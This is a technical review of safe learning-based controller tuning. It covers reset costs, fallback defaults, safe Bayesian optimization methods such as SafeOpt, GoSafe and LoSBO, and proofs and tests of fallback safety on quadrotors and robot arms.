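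More attempts are not always better. If the puck is out of reach, no reset policy can bring it back, and each attempt wastes time. Suppose an attempt takes c seconds and succeeds with probability p, and a hard reset takes H seconds. Another attempt saves time on average only if p·H is greater than c. If an attempt takes 10 seconds and a hard reset takes 50, the chance of success must be above 20%. After several failures in a row, that chance is probably much lower.

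Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs some hard resets early on, before the learner has experienced the dangerous states. The method also treats all resets as equally bad, though breaking a glass is worse than misplacing a block. A real robot would also have to work out from noisy sensors whether it is back at the start, whereas in a simulator this information is directly available.

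Work on real robots suggests that hard resets can become rare but are still needed. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) describes a method that also alternates between doing a task and undoing it. In one real-robot task, each attempt lasted 20 steps and a person did a hard reset of the scene every 400 steps, or once every 20 attempts. The method could in theory run without hard resets, but in practice a few were needed to get the robot out of certain states.

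Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, prove that in a restricted class of problems called linear Markov decision processes, the total number of resets can grow more slowly than the number of trials. If it grew with the square root of the number of trials, for example, 100 trials would need 10 resets and 10,000 trials would need 100. The result is encouraging for long experiments, but it gives little information about the first few dozen trials, in which a person might get hurt.

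The default settings are a fixed set of gains and can't be trained to undo a task, so they can reduce hard resets only if the controller returns to them early enough. More recovery runs after a crash would not help.

### What determines the number

The number of recovery runs needed depends on the plant. An engineer can estimate it by starting the default controller from the states in which the trigger is likely to fire, timing how long the plant takes to settle, and dividing the longest time by the length of a run. Measuring the default's performance takes more runs if scores are noisy, and the engineer has to repeat the measurement if the plant keeps changing.

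The number of recovery runs in a session also depends on how often the learner fails. On the small plant, with ten-step runs and a trigger that fires at x = −3.71, each recovery takes one run with k = 1.0 and two runs with k = 0.4. A learner that fails 20 times in 100 trials would need 20 recovery runs with k = 1.0 or 40 with k = 0.4. If it failed only once because it remembered the failure, it would need one or two. Remembering the failure therefore reduces the total by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 2 for choosing the faster default.

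Retraining the controller while the default is in charge can greatly reduce how often the default has to take over again. Phan and colleagues did this with an artificial pancreas, starting from a deliberately undertrained controller. The default had to step in during 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

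## Using the default to prevent failures instead of reacting to them

Safe Bayesian optimization starts from the default settings instead of restoring them after a failure. The default is the first member of a safe set, which contains the settings that the algorithm currently predicts will not cause a failure. The learner may try only settings from this set, so the plant never has to recover from a failure as long as the predictions are right. Each result improves the predictions, so the set can grow outwards from the default.

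### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015, and Stenger and colleagues call its way of identifying safe settings the most popular one. From the Gaussian process's predicted score μ and uncertainty σ for each setting, SafeOpt calculates two bounds:

lower bound = μ − βσ, upper bound = μ + βσ.

Here a higher score is better, and β sets how cautious the algorithm is. A setting is in the safe set if its lower bound is at or above a safety threshold. Uncertainty therefore counts against an untried setting, whereas in ordinary Bayesian optimization it counts in the setting's favour.

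Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers two groups of settings. Likely improvers are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound so far, so they might be the best. Likely expanders are settings where a result as good as the upper bound would add at least one more setting to the safe set. SafeOpt tries the setting in either group with the widest gap between its bounds. Early on, this is usually a setting at the edge of the safe set.

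The threshold has to be somewhat below the default's score. If the two were equal, any uncertainty would push the lower bound of every neighbouring setting below the threshold, and the learner could never leave the default.

### Four trials on the small plant

Suppose the default is k = 1.0, the learner may choose k from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and a trial is safe if its cost is at most 2. Settings from 0.5 to 1.9 are safe, but the learner does not know this. The score is the margin, 2 minus the cost, so the safety threshold is a score of zero.

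Before any trial, the model predicts a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. As in the earlier crash example, the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is ρ = exp(−2d²). Measurements have no noise, and β is 2. The first trial, under the default, gives a margin of 0.96. For any other setting, the model then predicts μ = 0.96ρ and σ = √(1 − ρ²):

| k | Predicted margin μ | Uncertainty σ | Lower bound | True margin |
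|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.30 | 0.99 |

The safe set now runs from 0.8 to 1.2. It excludes 1.3, a very good setting, because the model's predictions there are too uncertain. Within the set, predictions are most uncertain at 0.8 and 1.2, which are equally far from the default. If the learner tries 1.2, the new result extends the safe set to 1.5. A trial at 1.5 then extends it to 1.8, and a trial at 1.8 extends it to 1.9, where it correctly stops growing.

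None of these trials broke the limit, but this depended on the correlation that the engineer chose. Suppose the engineer had assumed that the cost varies half as quickly with k, so that ρ = exp(−0.5d²). The learner could then try 1.4 immediately after the default. That trial would succeed, and the model would classify everything from 0.4 to 2.0 as safe. Both ends of this range have a cost of 2.75, well over the limit. They are also the most uncertain settings in the range, so the learner would try one of them next.

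### Experiments on a quadrotor

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to apply this kind of algorithm to a real robot. They tuned two gains of the position controller on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadcopter, while overhead cameras measured its movement. Each trial was a one-metre jump in the target position, followed by five seconds of flight. The score combined tracking errors with control effort.

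The learner could choose from 10,000 combinations of two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to cause a crash. The default, −0.4 for both gains, was stable but performed poorly. The researchers set β to 2 and assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference. Taken literally, their formula for the score puts the default below the safety threshold, but they say they wanted to exclude only settings that performed significantly worse than the default.

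In 30 trials, the learner never tried a setting below the threshold. The first three trials were close to the default. Later ones were further apart, and the last ones refined the best settings, which gave a fast and smooth response. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and a controller with those gains is unstable. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run. If every trial had carried the same independent risk of a violation, 30 trials without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 10% per trial.

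The next experiments, reported in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), did include a crash. The researchers tuned a different controller on the same quadcopter, with one setting for how quickly it responds and another for how strongly it damps oscillations. At first, they defined safety only by tracking error. The learner moved to faster and faster responses, which brought the quadcopter to its target sooner but amplified measurement noise. The researchers ended the experiment after the first serious crash.

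The score was a poor measure of danger, so even a perfectly accurate model of the tracking error would not have prevented this crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to model each safety limit separately and require a setting to meet every limit. They limited the quadcopter's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, because fast rotation is a sign of dangerous oscillation. With this limit, the learner increased the damping instead of continuing towards faster responses, and it stopped widening its search before it reached an unsafe setting.

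They also tuned the controller for flying in a circle, and used what the model had learned at 1 metre per second to raise the speed safely to 1.8. Aggressive settings that worked at the lower speed became unsafe at the higher one, so a default that people trust at one speed may be a poor starting point at another.

### A better region behind a gap

SafeOpt can reach only settings connected to the default through other safe settings. Suppose a robot arm works well when its controller is soft or very stiff, but vibrates dangerously at medium stiffness. Starting from a soft default, SafeOpt raises the stiffness until it approaches the dangerous range, where the measured safety margin is almost zero. The lower bounds for all settings beyond that range are then below the safety threshold, so SafeOpt never tries the high stiffness settings that work.

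Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross such gaps by interrupting trials. SafeOpt treats a trial as a sealed box, in which the learner picks a setting and receives a result. A real controller can measure the plant's state during the trial and switch to another setting before anything breaks. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can't expand or improve any further.
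2. Start trials from other states, to learn from which states each known setting keeps the plant safe.
3. Try a setting outside the safe set. If the state reaches the border of the region where a known setting is safe, switch to that setting.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without a switch, its setting joins the safe set, and SafeOpt explores the new region from there. If a switch occurs, the algorithm records the setting and does not repeat the trial unless it later finds that known settings are safe from additional states. The trial might have ended well without the switch, so switching early can delay the discovery of a good setting.

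GoSafe also reverts to a backup setting, but it switches earlier than the PID supervisor, while the plant is still in a state from which a safe way back is known. The backup can be the default or any other setting that has proved safe from that state.

The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The pole falls over unless the controller keeps balancing it. They tuned two controller gains, and neither the pole nor the arm was allowed to turn by more than 90 degrees. After 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 trials exploring other starting states, GoSafe began to try distant gains. It ended most of these trials early by switching to a backup. It eventually found a second safe region of gains with a slightly better controller, and the pole did not fall in any run.

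### What the algorithm must know about the states

The second stage of GoSafe is impractical for most robots because it has to explore all the states. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, report that it becomes difficult with more than three state variables. Their version, GoSafeOpt, collects the states that the plant passes through during safe trials. A setting that kept the plant safe for a whole trial was also safe from every state along the way, so each safe trial provides many pairs of a state and a backup setting.

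During a trial with an unfamiliar setting, GoSafeOpt compares the current state with these stored states. The trial may continue only if, for at least one stored pair,

m ≥ L · (d + s),

where m is the lower bound on the backup's safety margin, d is the distance between the current state and the stored one, and s is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. L limits how quickly the margin can shrink as the state changes. Suppose a backup keeps the arm at least 10 centimetres from a wall, L is 2, and the state can move by 1 centimetre between measurements. The current state may then be up to 4 centimetres from the stored one. Beyond that, the controller switches to the stored backup with the largest remaining margin.

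An engineer has to know both L and s beforehand. The measurements must also capture everything that determines what the plant does next. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm with sensors for position and velocity. But in the chemical process from the PID example, the output depends on where the valve was ten seconds earlier, so the state would have to include the valve's recent positions. With a prosthetic knee, the state would have to include the wearer's balance and intentions, which nobody can measure fully.

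Safety must also depend on the worst moment of the trial. A limit on accumulated error, like the one in the PID supervisor, does not meet this condition, because the errors accumulated before and after the switch can each be within the limit while their sum exceeds it.

### Results on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. They compared it with SafeOpt, using a variant for larger search spaces in the two path-following tests.

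| Test | Settings tuned | Runs × trials | Safe with SafeOpt | Safe with GoSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point, simulated | 2 | 20 × 200 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Following a path, simulated | 4 | 20 × 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Following a path near a wall, real arm | 3 | 3 × 50 | 100% | 100% |

In the first test, the researchers tried a whole grid of settings in the simulator and confirmed that there was a second safe region. GoSafeOpt found that region and came very close to the best setting on the grid. SafeOpt stayed in the first region and barely improved on the default.

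If the percentages count trials, 99.9% means about four unsafe trials out of 4,000. All of them occurred while the algorithm was choosing from its safe set. The trials with unfamiliar settings, which look more dangerous, caused no failures, but only those trials had a backup ready to take over. Monitoring every trial might have prevented these failures, although the switching rule depends on the same model that had wrongly classified the settings that failed as safe. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the second region.

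On the real arm, the three settings scaled the stiffness in each direction, and a value of 1 matched the manufacturer's controller. GoSafeOpt started with all three at 0.6, raised two to 1.2, the highest value allowed, and tracked the path better than the manufacturer's settings. It also did better than SafeOpt, but the researchers can't prove that the real arm has separate safe regions, so this improvement may have come from larger jumps within one region. There were no failures in 150 trials, but the risk per trial could still be as high as 2%.

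### Guarantees that depend on an unknown norm

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, every setting it tries is safe. The proof requires the true score to lie between the lower and upper bounds for all settings and all trials at once, so β has to be large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a valid choice:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

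R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and δ is the permitted probability that the bounds ever fail. K is the matrix of the model's covariances between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown score function. The norm is larger for functions that vary more strongly than the model's correlations imply.

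Fiedler and colleagues object that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as β = 2, so the proof no longer applies. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that a result falls more than two standard deviations below the prediction is 2.3%. Over 30 trials with independent errors, the chance of this happening at least once is about 50%. Most such errors would be harmless because most settings clear the threshold by more than the minimum. But Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole experiment.

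Even with the correct formula, someone has to choose B, the assumed limit on the norm, and data can never confirm that B is large enough, only reveal that it is too small. On the small plant, the four safe trials at k = 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 show that the norm is at least 1.3. Including the true margin at k = 2.0, where the cost rises steeply, would raise that lower bound to 5.6. An engineer who relied on the safe trials could easily set B far too low.

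A valid limit could also be too cautious to use. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ is 5%. After one trial, the second term of the formula is already 3.9, so β would have to be at least 9.5. Even k = 1.1 would then fail the safety test.

In simulations with synthetic functions, Fiedler and colleagues found that constant values of β led to significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign cases. SafeOpt with the correct formula remained safe when they gave it a valid B, but an invalid B led to significant safety violations. These experiments show that the problem is real but not how often it would occur on a physical plant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that safety relies on this norm and that it is not currently possible to ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice.

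### A limit on the slope

As a replacement, Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO. It assumes that the score can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the settings, and that the measurement noise never exceeds a known value E. If a trial gave the score y, a setting at distance d from it is safe whenever

y − E − L · d

is at or above the threshold. The Gaussian process still decides which of the safe settings to try, but it no longer affects safety, so the engineer can choose β freely. On the synthetic functions, LoSBO performed very well against other versions of SafeOpt.

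A limit on the slope is easier to interpret than a norm, and control engineers already use such limits. But they still have to know what the limit is, and the slope matters most where the learner has not yet been. On the small plant, the cost changes by about 0.43 per unit of k near the default and by about 5.7 at the edge of the safe range. With the limit L set to 6 and no noise, the first safe set runs from 0.84 to 1.16, slightly narrower than SafeOpt's. An engineer who measured the slope near the default and set L to 0.43 would declare every k from 0 to 3 safe, including 2.5, which makes the plant unstable.

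Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations and acknowledge that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues agree that finding L is not trivial and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. They also report that Menn and colleagues have used the method to tune a car's steering controller.

The review is less critical of constant values of β, which it says often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Safety also depends heavily on the model's other parameters, such as how quickly the correlation falls with distance, and the review cites an application where wrong values led to violations. Many researchers fix these parameters before the experiment, often assuming that the score can change over short distances, which makes the learner more cautious.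 According to the review, however, nobody has a clear way to determine the right values for a truly unknown plant.

### Fewer failures, but more trials and assumptions

Both GoSafe studies compared their method with expected improvement with constraints (EIC), which learns where failures are likely but may still cause them. On the Furuta pendulum, EIC found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe had no failures but used 120 trials before trying its first distant setting. Part of this difference arises because the researchers let EIC assume that performance varies ten times more slowly with the gains than GoSafe assumed. In the simulated path-following test, EIC and GoSafeOpt reached similar final performance, but EIC averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run and GoSafeOpt had none.

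On the pendulum, GoSafe used roughly a dozen extra trials for each failure it avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm or delay a failure causes. In the backflip experiment, a crash added as much time as two successful trials. With that delay, it would be quicker to let the quadcopter crash than to run a dozen extra trials, provided the crashes did not damage it. For someone walking on a prosthetic knee, avoiding a fall would be well worth a dozen extra trials.

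EIC doesn't restore a default during a trial, so these experiments don't directly compare prevention with reversion. Reversion would probably cause more bad trials than SafeOpt, because it lets the learner start them, but it would cut most of them short. Reversion also requires less knowledge, because SafeOpt needs a model of how performance varies across untried settings.

The number of settings is another obstacle because the original SafeOpt checks a fixed list of candidates. The first quadcopter experiment used 100 values for each of two gains, and the same resolution for the knee's twelve settings would give 10²⁴ combinations. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of LoSBO that avoids such a list, but they recommend it only for moderately high-dimensional problems.

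An engineer can use a safe set and a trigger together, because the safe set relies on earlier trials and can be wrong about the next one, while the trigger responds to what the plant is doing now. Event-Triggered SafeOpt combines them between trials to handle a changing plant. In the quadcopter experiment that ended in a crash, the learner had classified the settings as safe from their tracking error. A limit on angular velocity, checked during the flight, might have restored the default before the oscillations became too large.

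## Whether the default is safe: assumed, tested or proved

Restoring the default helps only if the default brings the plant back to normal. The evidence for this comes in three grades. A default is *assumed* safe when the designer trusts its source, such as the manufacturer's firmware. It is *tested* when somebody has run the plant under it and counted the failures. It is *proved* safe when a calculation shows that it keeps a stated model of the plant within its limits.

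Proofs that the default is safe are rarer than tests or assumptions. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, calculated a fallback for a quadrotor that was learning to climb and descend. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* certifies the fallback in its method, AutoSafe, on a linear model. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, only tested their fallback, on a robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector.

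| Scheme | Default or fallback | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic knee | Initial settings | Wearer's approval or a short walk | Tested, briefly |
| PID supervisor | Cautious PID settings | One benchmark run, and a proof that takes stability as given | Assumed |
| SafeOpt and GoSafe | Starting settings | The algorithms require a safe start | Assumed |
| Event-Triggered SafeOpt | Firmware gains | The manufacturer chose them | Assumed |
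| SafeExplorer | Trained network | Rescues from near-certain falls | Tested in simulation |
| Delivery robot | Path-following controller | 11,907 starting positions | Tested in simulation |
| USB insertion arm | Policy learned from demonstrations | Three-hour training sessions | Tested |
| Neural Simplex | Verified controller | Verification against a model | Proved for the model |
| Vertical-flight quadrotor | Policy calculated from a model | Worst-case calculation | Proved if the model's error stays within a bound |
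| AutoSafe | Fixed feedback gains | Calculation on a linear model | Proved for the linear model |

Each grade applies to a particular claim about the default. An engineer may have proved that a default is stable near the target without testing whether it can recover from the states in which the trigger fires or whether it still works after the plant has changed.

### How many test runs are enough

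If a default fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 59 independent runs of the default settings without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. For a small failure rate p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p. If one run fails, the engineer needs 93 runs in total, instead of 59, to rule out a rate above 5%.

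Few of the defaults in the table have had this much testing. The PID supervisor's benchmark is a single run, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. At 200 seconds per run, 59 runs would take 3.3 hours and 299 would take 16.6. On the ore-grinding circuit, where one run takes two hours, 59 runs would take about five days and 299 about 25.

A walker completes 59 gait cycles in less than two minutes, but the acceptable failure rate per cycle is much lower than 59 cycles can confirm. One failure in 100 cycles would mean a failure every three minutes. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 cycles, or nearly 15 hours of walking. The short check of the knee's initial settings can therefore catch obviously wrong ones, but it can't show that falls are rare.

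The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations in which the plant will need the default. Successive strides by one person on one treadmill are not independent. Runs from the usual starting state show little about how the default performs in the disturbed states where it has to take over. Even a large number of runs doesn't make up for a condition that was never tested, such as the sharp corners missing from the delivery robot's simulations.

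The more often the default takes over, the more reliable it has to be. If the learner triggers the default in 20 of every 100 trials and the default fails in 5% of takeovers, it fails in one trial in 100. With the same 5% failure rate but only one takeover per 100 trials, it fails in one trial in 2,000.

### Two recovery behaviours on a robot arm

Shithil and Liu tested their fallback on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a motherboard slot without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. They trained the recovery policy beforehand on 200 recoveries that a person had performed by remote control from states close to failure. The policy stays the same while the arm learns the task, although it isn't a fixed set of gains.

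As in Recovery RL, a learned critic estimates the risk of each proposed action before the arm carries it out. The critic also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. The recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. The researchers set these thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs and then kept them fixed.

The paper compares this trigger with one that uses only the predicted risk, and repeats the comparison with two recovery behaviours. From their names, one seems to respond to a collision and the other to a jam.

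| Recovery behaviour | Trigger | Success after training | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-and-Recover | Risk only | 64% | 32 |
| Hit-and-Recover | Risk or uncertainty | 82% | 16 |
| Stuck-and-Recover | Risk only | 64% | 33 |
| Stuck-and-Recover | Risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

The better trigger halved the unsafe events, but the choice of behaviour made almost no difference. The improvement was much larger than the variation between sessions, which had standard deviations of 4 or 5 events. It is also plausible, because a critic that has seen few examples of a situation may wrongly predict a low risk there.

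The full system, with both trigger and fallback, averaged 15 unsafe events in three hours of training, compared with 56 for the same learner without a fallback. The count doesn't separate failed recoveries from dangers the critic missed, so it can't give a failure rate for the recovery policy alone. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that their method does not guarantee zero violations.

### The supervisor's stability proof

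Lakhani and colleagues offer a three-step proof that the PID supervisor keeps the process stable. Let y be the output's distance from the target and t₁ the time when the trigger fires.

1. The default is exponentially stable near the target. If |y| is at most ε when the default takes over, then from that moment |y(t)| ≤ m · e^(−α(t − t₁)) · |y(t₁)|, for some positive constants m and α.
2. The trigger has a finite threshold, so the output is bounded when it fires: |y(t₁)| ≤ ȳ.
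3. Therefore |y(t)| ≤ m · ȳ · e^(−α(t − t₁)), which shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes that the default is stable, so it isn't evidence for that stability. An engineer would have to establish it separately, with a model or by testing.

The output is bounded, but the bound is too loose to help much. The threshold is 3,000 and the initial delay uses up 562 of it, so a single error could in principle reach about 49, more than six times the setpoint, before the trigger fires. In the simulation, the valve's limits keep the output below 30 with or without a supervisor.

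The conclusion follows only if ȳ is no larger than ε, and the proof doesn't show this. Here ε describes the region from which the default can recover, and ȳ describes how far the output may have strayed by the time the trigger fires, so a bounded output can still lie outside the recoverable region.

The proof also treats the output y as if it were the whole state of the plant, although future output also depends on recent valve positions. Suppose the output is on target at 7.5. If the valve has been at 25 for several minutes, the output will stay there. But if the valve moved from 25 to 100 ten seconds ago, the output has not yet responded. It will climb to about 22 over the next 12 seconds, even if the valve goes back to 25 immediately.

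For the same reason, the model in the proof can't represent the kind of instability that the supervisor is supposed to stop. In the model, the controller's action and the output's rate of change depend only on the current output. A single output that behaves this way can move towards the target or away from it, but it can't overshoot and come back, so it can't oscillate as the unstable trials in the simulation did.

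A better proof would include the valve's recent positions and the controller's accumulated error in the state, and then show that the trigger fires while this larger state is still recoverable. Omitting this step may do little harm here, because the process is stable without a controller, so holding the valve at 25 would eventually bring the output to 7.5 from any state. The omission matters much more on a plant that is unstable without a controller.

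### A motor with limited force

The small plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), is unstable without control. Suppose its motor can't push harder than 1, so |u| ≤ 1. From a positive distance x, a full push towards the target gives 1.2x − 1, which is less than x only if x is below 5. From x = 6, the plant moves to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 even at full force. The default k = 1.0 is stable near the target, but no setting can bring the plant back from beyond 5.

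A trigger that fires when |x| reaches 4 can be too late. If x is just below 4, the trigger does not fire, and the learner may push at full force in the wrong direction. The next state is then almost 1.2 × 4 + 1 = 5.8. To keep the next state below 5, the trigger must fire by the time |x| reaches about 3.3, where 1.2|x| + 1 is just under 5. The trigger at 3 in the earlier examples is early enough, because the worst next state is 4.6.

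The right threshold also depends on what the learner is allowed to try. The learner can push fully in the wrong direction only if k can be negative or if it chooses the push directly. If it can choose only positive values of k, the worst it can do is hardly push. The plant would then go from just below 4 to at most 4.8, so a trigger at 4 would be early enough after all.

The limit on the motor also slows recovery. From x = 4.96, the worst next state with a trigger at 3.3, the default needs 27 steps to bring x within 0.1 of the target, compared with 3 if the motor had no limit. An engineer who tested the default only from small distances, where the motor never reaches its limit, would find neither the slow recovery nor the point of no return at 5.

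### A process whose gain drifts

A default that was safe at the start may not stay safe. Lakhani and colleagues tested this after their learner had finished 2,000 trials. Over the next 1,000 trials, they gradually raised the process gain from 0.3 to 0.5, so that the same movement of the valve had a larger effect on the output. They compared three controllers:

- the learner, which continued to tune the PID settings
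- a gain-scheduled controller, which adjusted its settings according to a direct measurement of the process gain
- the default settings, which stayed fixed.

The learner's performance dropped at first, then recovered and ended slightly better than the gain-scheduled controller's. The fixed default's performance fell and never recovered. The researchers present this as a success for adaptive tuning, but it also means the supervisor's safe fallback had deteriorated. They don't report how often the supervisor restored the default during the drift.

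They also don't calculate how much drift the default can tolerate, but the published equations are enough to do so. At 0.214 radians per second, or one cycle every 29 seconds, the ten-second delay sets a sine wave in the feedback loop back by 122 degrees and the two lags set it back by another 94, while the controller moves it forward by 36. The net delay is 180 degrees, so the controller's correction arrives when the error has changed sign, and adds to the error instead of reducing it.

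At this frequency, the default controller multiplies the wave by 5.65 and the process multiplies it by 0.140, so the wave returns at 0.79 times its original size and dies away. It would keep its size if the process gain were 1/0.79 = 1.26 times as large, a factor called the *gain margin*. Linear theory therefore predicts that the default becomes unstable when the process gain exceeds about 0.38. Measuring only once a second lowers this limit to about 0.33.

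If the gain rose steadily, it passed 0.38 after about 400 of the 1,000 trials. From then on, the supervisor would have replaced unstable settings with defaults that were also unstable. The valve's limits may be why the paper describes degraded performance rather than instability.

One of the textbook rules that the researchers tried gave settings that would have made a more cautious default: Kp = 2.87, Ti = 12.92 and Td = 3.99. By the same calculation, these settings have a gain margin of 2.1 and remain stable up to a process gain of about 0.64, or 0.56 with one measurement a second, so they would have stayed stable throughout the drift. An engineer with even a rough model could compare gain margins like this before choosing a default.

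A change in the plant can also shrink the recoverable region while the default remains stable. Suppose the small plant's coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.3. With k = 1.0, the default still reduces small distances from the target, by 70% a step instead of 80%. But the limit on the motor means it can now recover only from distances below 3.3, down from 5. A trigger at 3.3 was early enough before the change, but now the learner could push the plant from there to 5.3 in one step, which is beyond recovery. Retesting the default near the target would not reveal the problem, because the plant still returns to the target from there.

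### The assumptions behind Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Event-Triggered SafeOpt is designed for plants that change. Holzapfel and colleagues prove that it remains safe if SafeOpt's assumptions, such as a limit on an unknown norm, and two additional ones hold.

*The default is safe in every condition.* The default must stabilize the quadcopter before and after every change, and settings that score slightly worse than the default must also be safe. The researchers say manufacturers often supply such default controllers, which tend to be robust but not optimal.

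If this assumption fails badly, the algorithm responds to a change by flying one round with unstable settings. The PID default would have failed in this way once the process gain drifted past 0.38. A milder failure is harder to notice. If the default still works after the change but its score drops from −1 to −2 on the old scale, the safety threshold falls from about −1.23 to about −2.46. The learner may then try settings even worse than a default that is itself close to failing.

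*The quadcopter survives the change, and the trigger detects it.* The settings in use when the change happens must be at least critically stable afterwards, so errors may persist but must not grow. Any change that affects performance must also fire the trigger. If the trigger misses the change, the algorithm keeps choosing settings from an outdated safe set. If the settings become unstable, the quadcopter may crash before completing the round the trigger needs.

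The crash-free runs of Event-Triggered SafeOpt with a weakened attitude controller give some support to both assumptions. The researchers explain that reducing this controller's gains has the same effect as giving it the wrong moment of inertia. With the gains at 40%, as in the hardware runs, the quadcopter behaves as if it were 2.5 times harder to rotate than the controller expects. This is a severe test of only one kind of change, and it provides little evidence about a damaged propeller or a load hanging off-centre.

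Holzapfel and colleagues also cite the simulated runs of SafeOpt with limited exploration, none of which crashed, as confirmation that the settings remained stable after the change. But the same version crashed in two hardware runs, and they don't report the round in which either crash happened. If either happened in the first round after the change, Event-Triggered SafeOpt would probably have faced the same danger, because it would have been flying with similar settings and could not yet have reset. In the filmed run, the version with unlimited exploration failed two rounds after the change, which left very little time for a trigger that works between rounds.

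A change during exploration would be a harder test than any of these, because the trigger is less sensitive then. The researchers accept that some systems may not survive the first round, and suggest adding a method like GoSafe.

### What a proof needs

To prove that a fallback is safe, an engineer needs a model with a known error limit and a region that the plant can't leave while the fallback is in control. Suppose an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 pushes the small plant at every step, and the motor's limit is still 1. At x = 4.5, a full push towards the target against the worst disturbance gives 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5, so the fallback can keep the plant within 4.5 despite any such disturbance. To allow for one bad step by the learner, the trigger must fire at about 2.8.

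The proof depends on the disturbance never exceeding 0.1. If it can reach 0.3, the fallback can guarantee recovery only from distances up to 3.5. The learner could then take the plant from 2.8 to 4.66 in one step, and from there even a full push might not bring it back.

Fisac and colleagues do this calculation for plants whose state changes continuously. They treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the plant within its limits and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within the bound. For every state, the solution gives the smallest safety margin the plant will ever have if both sides play perfectly. States with a margin of zero or more form the safe region. The learner may do anything inside this region, and the fallback takes over at its edge.

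They also prove that the error bound need not hold everywhere, because the plant has to cross the edge of the safe region to leave it. If the bound is correct along that edge, or along any closed surface of equal margin inside it, the fallback can keep the plant within that surface even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

For a quadrotor moving vertically, the state is its height and vertical speed. Suppose that, according to the model, full thrust slows a fall at 5 metres per second squared. If the model may be wrong by up to 1.5, only 3.5 is guaranteed. Stopping a fall at 2 metres per second then takes up to 0.57 metres instead of 0.40, so the fallback has to take over at a greater height. A larger error bound makes the proof more reliable but leaves the learner fewer states to explore.

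### Learning to fly from gains of zero

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on real quadrotors, which had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. In one experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learner's gains at zero, and it immediately began to fall. At the edge of the safe region, the fallback applied full thrust and stopped the quadrotor just above the floor.

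For a while, control switched rapidly between the learner and the fallback. This slowed learning, because the learner got little data on its own commands while the fallback kept overriding them. After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed away from the floor. After 60 seconds, it was roughly following the target height, which alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The quadrotor never crashed. The fallback was much better than the learner's initial settings, so a learner can start from useless settings if something else keeps it safe.

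In another experiment, the quadrotor estimated the error bound from its own flight data. After ten seconds, it had too few measurements, so the safe region it calculated was too large. An additional check prevented an accident. It compares new measurements with the error bound and switches to the fallback when the bound no longer looks reliable, even if the quadrotor is well inside the calculated region. With 20 seconds of data, the quadrotor calculated a smaller region and continued.

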